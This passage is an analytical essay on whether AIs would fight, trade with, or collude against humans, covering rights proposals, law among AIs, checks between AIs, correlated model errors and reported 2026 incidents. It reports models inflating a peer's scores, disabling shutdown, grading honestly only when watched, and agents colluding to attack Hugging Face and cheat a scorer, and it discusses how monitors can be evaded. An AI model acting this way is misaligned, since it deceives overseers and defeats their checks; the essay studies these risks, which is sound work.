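This is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if they had left each other alone. The dilemma depends only on the order of these payoffs, which reflects assumptions that a successful attacker gains resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than having to defend.

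Threats of punishment don't help, because the AI already expects to lose everything. A right against deletion helps only in some versions of the game. It must leave an obedient AI with more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and leave humans with more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AI. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to humans, they can meet both conditions by giving up 1,500, but if the attack is worth 3,999, no transfer meets both. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since whatever it gives to AIs comes out of their own share.

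Contracts are different because they create new value. In Salib and Goldstein's example, buyer and seller each get a payoff of 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. Without courts, a party that takes the other's goods or money and gives nothing in return gets 5, so neither can trust the other. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, and both do better by keeping their word.

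A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to hear the case. But courts could enforce a contract under which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. The AI would need property rights too, or others could take its earnings. It would also need the right to sue for damage, because otherwise people could get its services by threatening to destroy it.

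A single exchange is worth far less than a successful attack, but the two sides can keep trading, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Peace is then a stable outcome, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, to show AIs that people intend to cooperate.

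The calculation doesn't discount gains for being later or less certain. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more exchanges, but that holds only if the discount is very small. If each exchange has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the expected total from trade is 3,000, and planning more exchanges can't raise it to 5,000. Reaching 5,000 with these payoffs requires a chance below 0.06%. Because many exchanges could take place at once, this may not matter for an AI that expects to need people for decades, but it would matter for one that expects to stop needing them soon.

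In the model, the attacker also gets a fixed prize, while the gains from trade keep growing. But seized resources can keep producing too. In the worked example, the land yields 50 designs an hour for as long as the AI holds it, while trade yields at most 9, so more rounds of trade never close the gap.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but neither side in either case could build a cheap replacement for the other.

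### How long could the middle range last?

Salib and Goldstein restrict their argument to "moderate-power" systems. Like the AIs in Goldstein's argument about war, these have roughly human-level abilities, within a wide margin. People can control weaker systems without granting them rights, and granting rights to a much stronger system would give it no reason to hold back.

According to the paper, this range probably extends well beyond human ability, partly because an AI would still stand to lose a lot from war. It could ignore those losses only if it had cheap weapons that were almost certain to work, left valuable resources intact and acted before people could respond. People could make this harder by preparing to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over, which would hurt the AI much more than it hurt them. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time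 would make attacking riskier.

They also expect people to stay useful. AI may take a long time to surpass people at every task, since training data is scarce in some fields and robots may remain clumsy at delicate work. Even after that, comparative advantage could keep people useful. Their example is an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It can't use the same computing power to search for primes and steer repair robots, so it might hire people to maintain its servers and give them a vaccine formula in return. As it gets better at finding primes, it gives up more of them by doing its own repairs, so it can offer people more for the work.

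Trade protects humans only if the AI is short of something that people don't use. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They reply that a powerful AI might help build fusion reactors, after which chips would be the scarce input. But such an AI could probably also build chip factories, so it isn't clear why the chip shortage would outlast the energy shortage.

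Rights could also help an AI leave the moderate range if it spent its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, with penalties far larger than the immediate harm from a violation. They would also deny AIs any right to reproduce freely or to keep their activities private. People would have to remain strong enough to enforce these rules, as with Goldstein's proposed limits on AI growth.

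### Which condition fails first?

If AI improves gradually and stays under legal control, it will probably become cheap to replace human workers before it becomes feasible to rob them. Replacing them takes affordable hardware and capable robots, while robbing them means defeating police forces and armies, some of which will have AI of their own. In that case, people would first lose the ability to earn a living wage. Transaction costs would push wages down further, since a faster AI loses more output while it waits for a person to finish a task.

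The order could be different if AI gets good at hacking or fighting before it gets good at physical work. Property would then become insecure while the AI still needed people to run its power stations and repair its machines. The AI would have a reason to keep some of them alive, but it could force them to work instead of paying them, like the dictator who conquered Portugal.

Secure property therefore matters more than useful labour. People whose property is secure could lose every job and still live well on rent and dividends, whereas useful workers without that security could have no say in how they live. As the capability gap between people and AIs grows, it becomes harder for people to defend their property themselves. If many AIs own property and rely on contracts, some of them may want to defend the rules that also protect people. But they could also decide to apply those rules only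 to each other and divide up what people own.

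## Would many AIs check one another or combine against humans?

AIs that own property would need protection from each other, and people might benefit from the same protection. Some writers therefore hope that a world with many AIs will be safe for people even if people can't defend themselves. Others expect AIs with very different goals to make a deal among themselves and leave people out.

### Living under the AIs' law

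In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly want a country where prices are low and the locals respect their property, and they care much less about the locals' other values. Hanson thinks that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time.

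The robots would need some reason to keep applying that law to people. In a follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson points out that everyone else could band together today and take what retirees own. They don't, partly because it would be hard to organise. A group that had robbed one minority would also find it easier to rob another, so its members would fear being next. Minorities with many ties to the rest of society are especially hard to rob, because they would hear about the plan early and have friends who would object.

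In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace describes a large group whose members check one another by committing to side with the victim whenever some members attack others. As long as no agent is stronger than all the rest together, an attacker then faces a stronger force, even if the victim is helpless. To overturn this arrangement, an agent has to recruit a majority, weighted by power, and anyone it approaches might report it.

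Suppose 100 equally powerful AIs own 95% of everything and people own 5%. If the AIs divide up what people own, each AI's share rises from 0.95% to 1%. But the raid may weaken the law and set off further raids among the AIs, so each AI has reason to fear being next. It might also gain another AI's property, and since the AIs are equally powerful, these gains and losses cancel out on average, apart from what the fighting destroys. Robbing people therefore leaves the AIs worse off on average if the later raids would destroy more than 5% of everything. If people owned only 1%, the threshold would be 1%.

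This protection disappears if the AIs believe they can rob people once and then stop. Grace worries most about a clear line between humans and AIs, because each AI could then expect the others to join an attack on humans without anyone proposing it. Afterwards, the AIs could treat the attack as a special case, because no next victim would be as obvious. Grace therefore favours a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, and thinks separate laws for humans and AIs would be a terrible mistake. This conflicts with one of Goldstein's proposals for limiting a war, which is to give AIs a separate territory. A border might help both sides agree where to stop fighting, but it would also sharpen the division between humans and AIs that Grace worries about.

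The historical evidence is mixed. Hanson grants that violence is more common between groups that live apart or have different cultures, and one reader replied that attempts to exterminate whole groups have been common over the past 200 years. It is also hard to tell how much peace comes from law and how much from compassion, which AIs may lack. Grace suggests looking at groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. They seem to fare better than they would without law, though Grace hadn't studied this closely.

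Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, takes the US Constitution as its model. The Constitution sets branches of government against one another because its designers didn't expect officials to be perfectly virtuous. The chapter argues that an AI that is a small player among many would similarly benefit from a framework of voluntary cooperation, since it would need the others' help to reach its own goals.

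The analogy holds only if the parties find it hard to collude, and the chapter gives reasons to doubt that they would. AIs may be able to inspect each other's code and prove how they will behave, which people can't do. They could then make binding agreements that people couldn't join. Law among AIs could therefore work extremely well without giving people any protection.

### If some of the AIs are aligned

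AIs are more likely to include people in their law if some of the AIs want to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on this possibility in a thought experiment in which a tenth of a large population of superintelligences is aligned. They compare people's position to that of small states, which often gain influence by joining coalitions. But they concede that if the AIs would keep fighting each other, a single AI with a one-in-ten chance of being aligned might be safer.

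The value of a tenth of the votes depends on what the AIs are dividing. If they are dividing a galaxy, keeping people comfortable on one planet would take a tiny share of it, and a tenth of the votes could probably secure that. If they are dividing the Earth's land and energy over the next few years, people are using resources that the other AIs want, so a tenth of the votes may not be enough to protect them.

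The aligned AIs may also be only roughly aligned, each with different errors. Suppose one wants to preserve people but abolish pleasure, while another wants to preserve people and increase their pleasure. They could compromise by preserving people as they are. Different errors can cancel out, but an error that all the AIs learned from the same training data would remain.

### Giving AIs different jobs

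Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that people can use superintelligent systems safely without knowing whether any of them is aligned. The idea is to divide a large task into separate jobs, as human organisations do. Some AIs compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan, with advice from AIs that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while other systems monitor budgets, milestones and regulatory compliance and report to people.

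The obvious danger is that all these AIs might collude. Drexler lists conditions that make this easier or harder:

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs |
| Succeeds even if some refuse to join | Fails if anyone refuses to join |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Free communication | Communication only through limited channels |
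| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions that are hard to observe |
| Shared knowledge of all this | No shared knowledge of the situation |

Suppose a government asks several AIs for a plan to protect its power grid. One proposes a plan with a hidden back door that would let AIs take over the grid later. Other AIs review the plan, and each can spot the back door.

Suppose each critic is 80% likely to keep quiet about the plan. If the critics decide independently and one valid warning stops the plan, it has a 33% chance of getting past five critics and about a 1% chance of getting past twenty. But if the government acts only when most critics object, those chances rise to 94% and more than 99.9%. If the critics are copies that all decide alike, the chance is 80% however many there are. Adding critics therefore helps only if they differ and one of them is enough to expose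 the plan.

Drexler's other conditions make each critic less likely to keep quiet. A critic that can't contact the proposer can't negotiate a reward for its silence. If it reviews only one plan, keeps no memory of it and never learns the outcome, it can't build trust with the proposer. If it knows a lot about, say, power grids but nothing about who else is reviewing the plan, it has to guess whether the others will stay silent too.

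Drexler thinks developers would often choose these conditions anyway, because diverse critics catch more mistakes and a fixed model that handles each problem afresh gives more stable results. But some of the conditions are hard to meet. Developers train large language models on much of the same text, so the models share a great deal of knowledge, probably including how people try to keep AIs from colluding. Much of the models' commercial value also comes from using them over the internet, where communication is hard to limit.

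If one warning is enough to stop a plan, a critic could also use a false warning to block a good plan. People would then have to tell valid warnings from invalid ones, and the warnings become harder to understand as the plans do.

These difficulties don't refute Drexler, who claims only that collusion isn't inevitable. One arrangement that reliably prevented collusion would prove his claim, even if many others failed. People would still have to build that arrangement and keep using it when a less careful one was cheaper.

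### Why AIs with different goals might cooperate

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects attempts to play AIs off against each other to fail once the AIs are capable enough. He thinks 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humans, who couldn't take part in the deal because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the design. The designer secretly wants to make as many staples as possible, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. Even without knowing the checker's goal, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has a reason to approve. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design. The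 checker can see that this superintelligence will divide the universe between the two AIs, but people can't.

It may seem that AIs with different goals must be enemies, since whatever one gets, the other loses. That holds only in a constant-sum game, in which the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens. Suppose that each of two AIs cares only about how much of the world it controls:

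| Outcome | AI A | AI B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controls everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B controls everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AIs' combined payoff is lower when people switch them both off, so they share an interest in preventing it. If they overpower people and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of 0. They don't need to share any goals or trust each other for long, and they may well fight afterwards.

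The game would be constant-sum if each AI disliked the other's victory as much as it valued its own. Each would then value its own victory at 1, the other's at −1, and being switched off at 0. The coin toss would also be worth 0 on average, so neither AI would gain by conspiring. People could try to build two AIs with exactly opposite goals, but Yudkowsky thinks this would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods give.

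People could instead try to offer an AI more than it expects to gain from a plot, by promising it a share of everything if it exposes the others. If two AIs are certain to succeed, each expects half and would turn down anything less. If there are twenty, each expects only 5%. If each of the twenty also thinks that the other 19 are each 90% likely to stay silent, and that one report would end the plot, then the plot has about a 14% chance of success. Staying silent is then worth only about 0.7% of everything, so a modest reward could be enough to persuade an AI to report.

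This supports a view between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. On this view, a large, diverse and carefully designed set of AIs may resist collusion, but two unconstrained AIs will probably collude as they approach superintelligence. Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, could therefore be vulnerable to collusion.

Even with twenty AIs, the reward works only if they doubt each other and trust people. If they can verify each other's commitments, as Yudkowsky expects, the 90% becomes 100% and the reward each AI would require goes back up to 5%. An AI would also have to believe that people would deliver the reward after the danger had passed, which is another commitment problem.

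### How long would checks between AIs last?

Yudkowsky and Drexler have debated whether many AIs would combine against humans. Yudkowsky thought it arrogant to imagine that people could make 20 much smarter entities betray each other when all of them would do better by cooperating. Drexler replied that ruling out a promising approach requires something close to a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities.

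Yudkowsky conceded that there would be no formal proof that superintelligences would cooperate with each other, since some possible ones would surely refuse. But developers get whatever minds their training methods produce and can't choose freely among all possible ones. Yudkowsky also accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to collude, and asked what people could do with them before someone built stronger ones, perhaps six months later.

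Drexler proposed using AI systems for defence. Such systems could be excellent at engineering, planning and simulated attacks without being able to take over. With their help, people could build strong defences and secure resources before more dangerous systems arrived. Yudkowsky preferred a single AI that thinks only about one engineering problem, because AIs meant to catch each other's deceptions have to think about minds and deception, and he would rather not build AIs that do.

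Much of this disagreement is about timing. If AIs spend several years too weak to collude, Drexler's plan could make a large difference, but if that stage lasts only a few months, people may not have time to build the defences.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thinks AIs are unlikely to cooperate early on by reading each other's code. He thinks the code will probably be so messy that AIs have to study each other's behaviour, much as people would. He also argues that realistic checks don't depend on what AIs want, because developers can keep training until they find an AI that raises convincing objections to other AIs' proposals. A critic that stayed silent about flaws would score badly, so training would select against it.

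This reply is strong where developers can check the objections, but weaker for a rare case that never comes up in training, such as a real chance to take over. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that training an AI for a high score doesn't generally make it want a high score. An AI might score well only to keep its influence. It could then object to every flawed plan in training and stay silent the one time that silence would bring it power. Drexler's limits on information make it harder for a critic to tell when that time has come.

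### Alliances through faster negotiation

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis accepts two technical arguments for collusion but thinks neither is needed. The first is that superintelligences would all arrive at similar methods of reasoning, so each could predict the others and keep to a deal they had never discussed. The second is that they could jointly build a successor whose goals were a weighted mix of theirs, and give it their resources.

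The simpler argument is that powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with weak ones. Ruthenis imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose territory attracts two industrial nations. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so the tribe member offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection.

The offer is good, and the nation considers it. But the nation meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe, and it hints at the offer to win a point in another dispute. The rival grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work, and then makes a better offer of its own. The two nations end up dividing the territory between them. Neither is loyal to the other, but the tribe still loses because it rarely takes part in the negotiations.

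A reader of the post objected that colonial powers did fight each other, often with local allies on both sides. The choice of ally also seems to have mattered, and the reader thought the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot. Ruthenis asked in reply how often colonised peoples came out ahead by playing both sides. The history suggests that weaker groups can gain some influence when stronger ones are rivals, but it is poor evidence that the weaker groups will be safe.

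The same reader also challenged the assumption that every AI is misaligned. Partly aligned AIs could form a coalition around their shared concern for people, while the other AIs would be allies only for convenience. If a tenth of the AIs were aligned, they could represent people in negotiations that humans would otherwise be absent from. A joint successor would then give some weight to human interests, unless the other nine-tenths excluded the aligned AIs too.

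Another reader thought that AIs would have little chance to negotiate, because much software answers a request and then forgets it. A superintelligence used in this way might assess a patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. This is a practical example of Drexler's one-off decision. The argument doesn't apply to agents that work together for long periods.

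### Markets and oversight for groups of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone. One agent might gather company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trend, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the report. They use the term "patchwork AGI" for a network that could do everything people can do. It could emerge without anyone intending to build it or noticing when it arrived.

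Researchers at Google DeepMind propose four layers of protection: a market with rules that reward safe behaviour, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation, including liability and insurance. They note that the layers provide robust protection only if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

The market would operate apart from the open internet and critical infrastructure, with controlled channels between them. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and a record of its past conduct. Before a high-stakes task, an agent would put up a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Software would search transactions for signs of collusion, such as money moving in circles. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity that looked dangerous.

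A deposit deters plotting if the overseer catches enough plots. Suppose a plot would gain an agent 100, and an agent caught plotting gains nothing and loses its deposit. If the overseer catches half of all plots, a deposit of just over 100 removes the incentive. If it catches one in ten, the deposit has to exceed 900. No affordable deposit would deter a plot to take over the whole market, because the gain would be far larger.

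Agents can also collude without an agreement. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market. Cutting off private messages wouldn't prevent this. Agents may also learn to keep their activity just below a known limit, so Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding the limits. They also propose having people approve actions with serious consequences, but warn that a capable system might manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests.

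The economic incentives may be less favourable than Drexler hopes. Tomašev and colleagues note that digital agents can exchange information very quickly, and that copies of one model are less likely to be misaligned with each other. Developers have also created standard protocols, such as Agent2Agent, that help agents communicate and combine their skills. These features make teams of agents more productive, but they also create conditions that Drexler says help collusion.

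### What happens when one AI outgrows the rest

All of these proposals require AIs to be comparably capable to each other, but none requires people to be as capable as AIs. The proposals fail in different ways when one AI becomes much more capable than the others.

The law fails first when its supporters no longer hold most of the power. If 100 AIs are equally powerful, and we ignore whatever power people still have, an AI that wants to overturn the law has to recruit 50 others. If one AI has 40% of the power and the other 99 share the rest equally, it needs only 17 allies. An AI with more than half of the power needs none. Grace thinks a wide gap between AIs and people matters much less, provided there are many AIs at the top. Foresight Institute warns that voluntary cooperation can break down once the rest of the world isn't much bigger than its largest member. Hanson also assumes that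 robots will gain power gradually and peacefully. If one of them leaps ahead, the others may not have time to unite against it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument relies on a coalition, which no longer exists if one AI defeats the others. The chance that the winner is aligned is then one in ten again. It may be even lower, because an AI that cares about people might hesitate to launch an attack that could harm them, while a ruthless one wouldn't. The result also depends on whether the other AIs can prepare a defence in time, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model separately.

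Drexler's arrangement can fail without collusion. In the power-grid example, suppose the AI proposing the plan becomes far more capable than its critics. The critics may still be numerous, diverse, isolated and honest, but they can no longer reliably find the back door. If each has an independent 1% chance of noticing it, the government would need 69 critics to have an even chance of a warning. Adding critics would not help if they all had the same blind spot and the back door fell within it.

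Some of Drexler's precautions would still help. People could ask the strongest AI only narrow questions, erase its memory after each one and tell it little about its circumstances. These precautions might make it harder for the AI to plan a takeover, but they wouldn't help people judge whether its answers were safe to use.

Tomašev and colleagues try to prevent such a lead. They would keep any agent, owner or group from gathering too much power or computing capacity, and would isolate agents whose abilities suddenly jump. Some central authority would have to enforce these limits before the agent could resist. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AIs themselves, could take control of that authority.

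A group of AIs can also surpass the rest without any member becoming more capable. One proposal is therefore to monitor the network for clusters of agents with stable, close ties, and for groups that regularly solve problems no member could solve alone. If the strongest AIs always act together, they have the same effect on the law or the market as a single dominant AI, so successful collusion can remove the parity that was supposed to prevent it.

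## Are today's AI systems independent enough to check one another?

AIs can fail together without colluding if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three AI systems check the same code, and each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, all three miss a given fault 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1%. If they always miss the same faults, the three together miss 10%, the same as one system alone.

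Even a small overlap in the faults that checkers miss matters. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of faults. If they missed faults independently, all three would miss the same 0.1%. If instead 1% of faults lie in a blind spot they all share, and they miss the remaining faults independently, with each still missing 10% in total, all three miss about 1.07%, almost eleven times as many.

### How often models make the same mistake

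*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures shared errors by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. It uses two large sets of test results. The first covers 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. The second covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

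Buying models from different companies helped only a little. In the 71-model data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy made a much bigger difference, as models agreed over 13 points more often when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Accurate models agree on most questions simply because they are both right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for this. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a formula that corrects for it:

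similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5. Independent models score 0. The version Goel and colleagues use also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Part of this trend may come from the tests. For instance, if an answer key is wrong, all models that give the correct answer are marked as making the same error.

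### Are newer models more alike?

Studies from 2026 have mixed results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Almost all models tend to pick certain wrong options, so the study counted only agreement beyond what the other models' answers to the same question would predict. Pairs of models still failed together more often than expected by chance, though this may be partly because some questions are hard for all models. The analysis held capability constant, so it can't show whether similarity is still rising with capability.

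*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors always rose and fell together. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster. If two people independently give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are wrong by the same large amount.

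*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a clear exception to the trend that more capable models are more similar. It ranked models by how far their responses drifted on 62 tasks. The weaknesses of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. With only 62 tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.36, but even the top of that range is far below 0.90. The evidence for the trend is therefore good for models up to early 2025 and much less certain for the newest ones.

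Copies of one model are a simpler case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that *n* copies are worth when one averages their forecasts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

When *r* is 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million copies are equivalent to less than 1.5. In a simulated prediction market, ten honest copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% for one copy alone.

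### Why models resemble one another

Models learn from much of the same text, including its stories and its assumptions about how often things happen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that later training also makes them more alike, because developers reward the answers that human raters like, and raters may like similar answers everywhere. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity in models trained to follow instructions. They also looked at Mamba, which has a different internal design from most language models, and concluded that changing the design may not be enough to make models differ.

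Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which can pass on errors along with skills. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep this from distorting their results, but a developer can also train on outputs from another company's models.

Developers also build many models by adapting a few base models. In the 349-model data, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points. Buyers can't always tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. A company using both as independent checkers would in effect have only one checker.

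### Lenient judges

An AI judge can be lenient without being biased, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it believes the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own company or family. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong.

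Goel and colleagues had 9 models judge, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

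A model can also be lenient because it has just done the work itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions, either in a new conversation or straight after producing them. In a new conversation, a randomly chosen piece of working code got a higher rating than a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. In another test, models became five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of hidden malicious instructions.

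Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias, and the bias was much weaker when another model had actually written it. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples from other sources, so the tests can make a monitor look more reliable than it will be when checking its own work.

### Would models protect one another on purpose?

Models can share errors and give lenient ratings without intending to. Deliberate protection of one another is harder to study, because models often do what the experimenters ask. In the prediction-market experiment, for example, the researchers instructed some copies to bet against the truth. The experiment can show how much damage a dishonest agent does, but not how often an agent would be dishonest without being told to.

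Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz came closer to testing that by placing seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, in scenarios where following an order would shut down another AI (Toback, *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, 2026). According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models raised a poorly performing AI's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Others disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other AI to a different server. In some cases, a model grading another AI pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching, then changed the scores when it thought they weren't.

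The prompts didn't mention protecting other AIs, so this is better evidence than how a model behaves in a role that researchers assign. But the company in the scenario was fictional, and a model may behave differently if it takes the situation for a story or a test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents and meant to keep them apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the AI safety group Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

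The test and its instructions did not call for any of this. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Agents often noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email the owner of a dataset, but such objections rarely changed what agents did.

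No agent alerted a human, as far as METR could tell. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so was about 6 in a million. So either each agent's chance was far below 1% or their choices weren't independent, and probably both.

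METR also saw the agents cooperate with very little explicit trading of favours. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others, whereas theories of collusion are usually about what each AI would gain by joining a plot. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of the cooperation. Scientific American reports that when OpenAI deleted the message board and rebuilt the system, the agents created another board and carried on.

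This is strong evidence that agents from one developer can fail to check each other, but it doesn't test agents whose job is to report misconduct. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, so a few might have reported misconduct if they'd had a clear duty and an easy way to do so. OpenAI limited the investigation to certain dates and questions, which left open whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern.

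The incident reveals much less about agents from rival developers. About 95% of the agents were instances of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not meant for release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR suggests that the agents may have understood each other's very terse messages because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Nobody knows whether a Claude or Gemini agent on the same board would have joined in, kept quiet or raised the alarm.

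In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models from more than one developer. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with open internet access. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others, and left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* identifies that agent as an instance of Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's summary doesn't name the models that responded, so it's unclear whether models from different developers cooperated. But the incident does show that OpenAI's agents aren't the only ones that improvise cooperation.

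### When the investigator is one of the suspects

METR's investigation relied on a checker that was far from independent. Three people had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. They couldn't read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

The analysis agent often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. Its analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another analysis agent said the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR noticed no lies but couldn't rule them out.

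A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the findings, asked whether METR could have used Claude or an open-weight model instead. A model from another developer might have been less sympathetic, but the studies of shared errors suggest it could still have missed some of the same things.

### What more independence would cost

The easiest improvement is to have a model review work in a new conversation. This requires an extra run and removes much of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, but it does not remove blind spots that the model has in every conversation.

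Using different models can reduce shared failures if a company chooses them by how they fail, not by who made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* proposes a way to do this without access to a model's internals. It collects 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measures how much space a compression program saves by storing two models' answers together, after correcting for which characters they use. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference. The study didn't test whether a team of checkers chosen this way would catch more faults.

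A checker that makes different errors may be worth adding even if it is weaker. Suppose a company has a checker that misses 10% of faults. It could add a sister model that also misses 10%, including half of the faults the first one misses, and the pair would miss 5%. Or it could add an outside model that misses 30% but whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, and the pair would miss only 3%. The outside model is the better choice as long as it misses less than half of all faults.

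Independence also brings more false alarms. If each of three checkers wrongly flags 5% of good code and any flag stops the work, three independent checkers stop about 14% of good code, compared with 5% for three identical ones. Someone then has to sort out the false alarms. A company may also lose some secrecy if it uses a rival's model on the rival's servers, since it has to send its code there.

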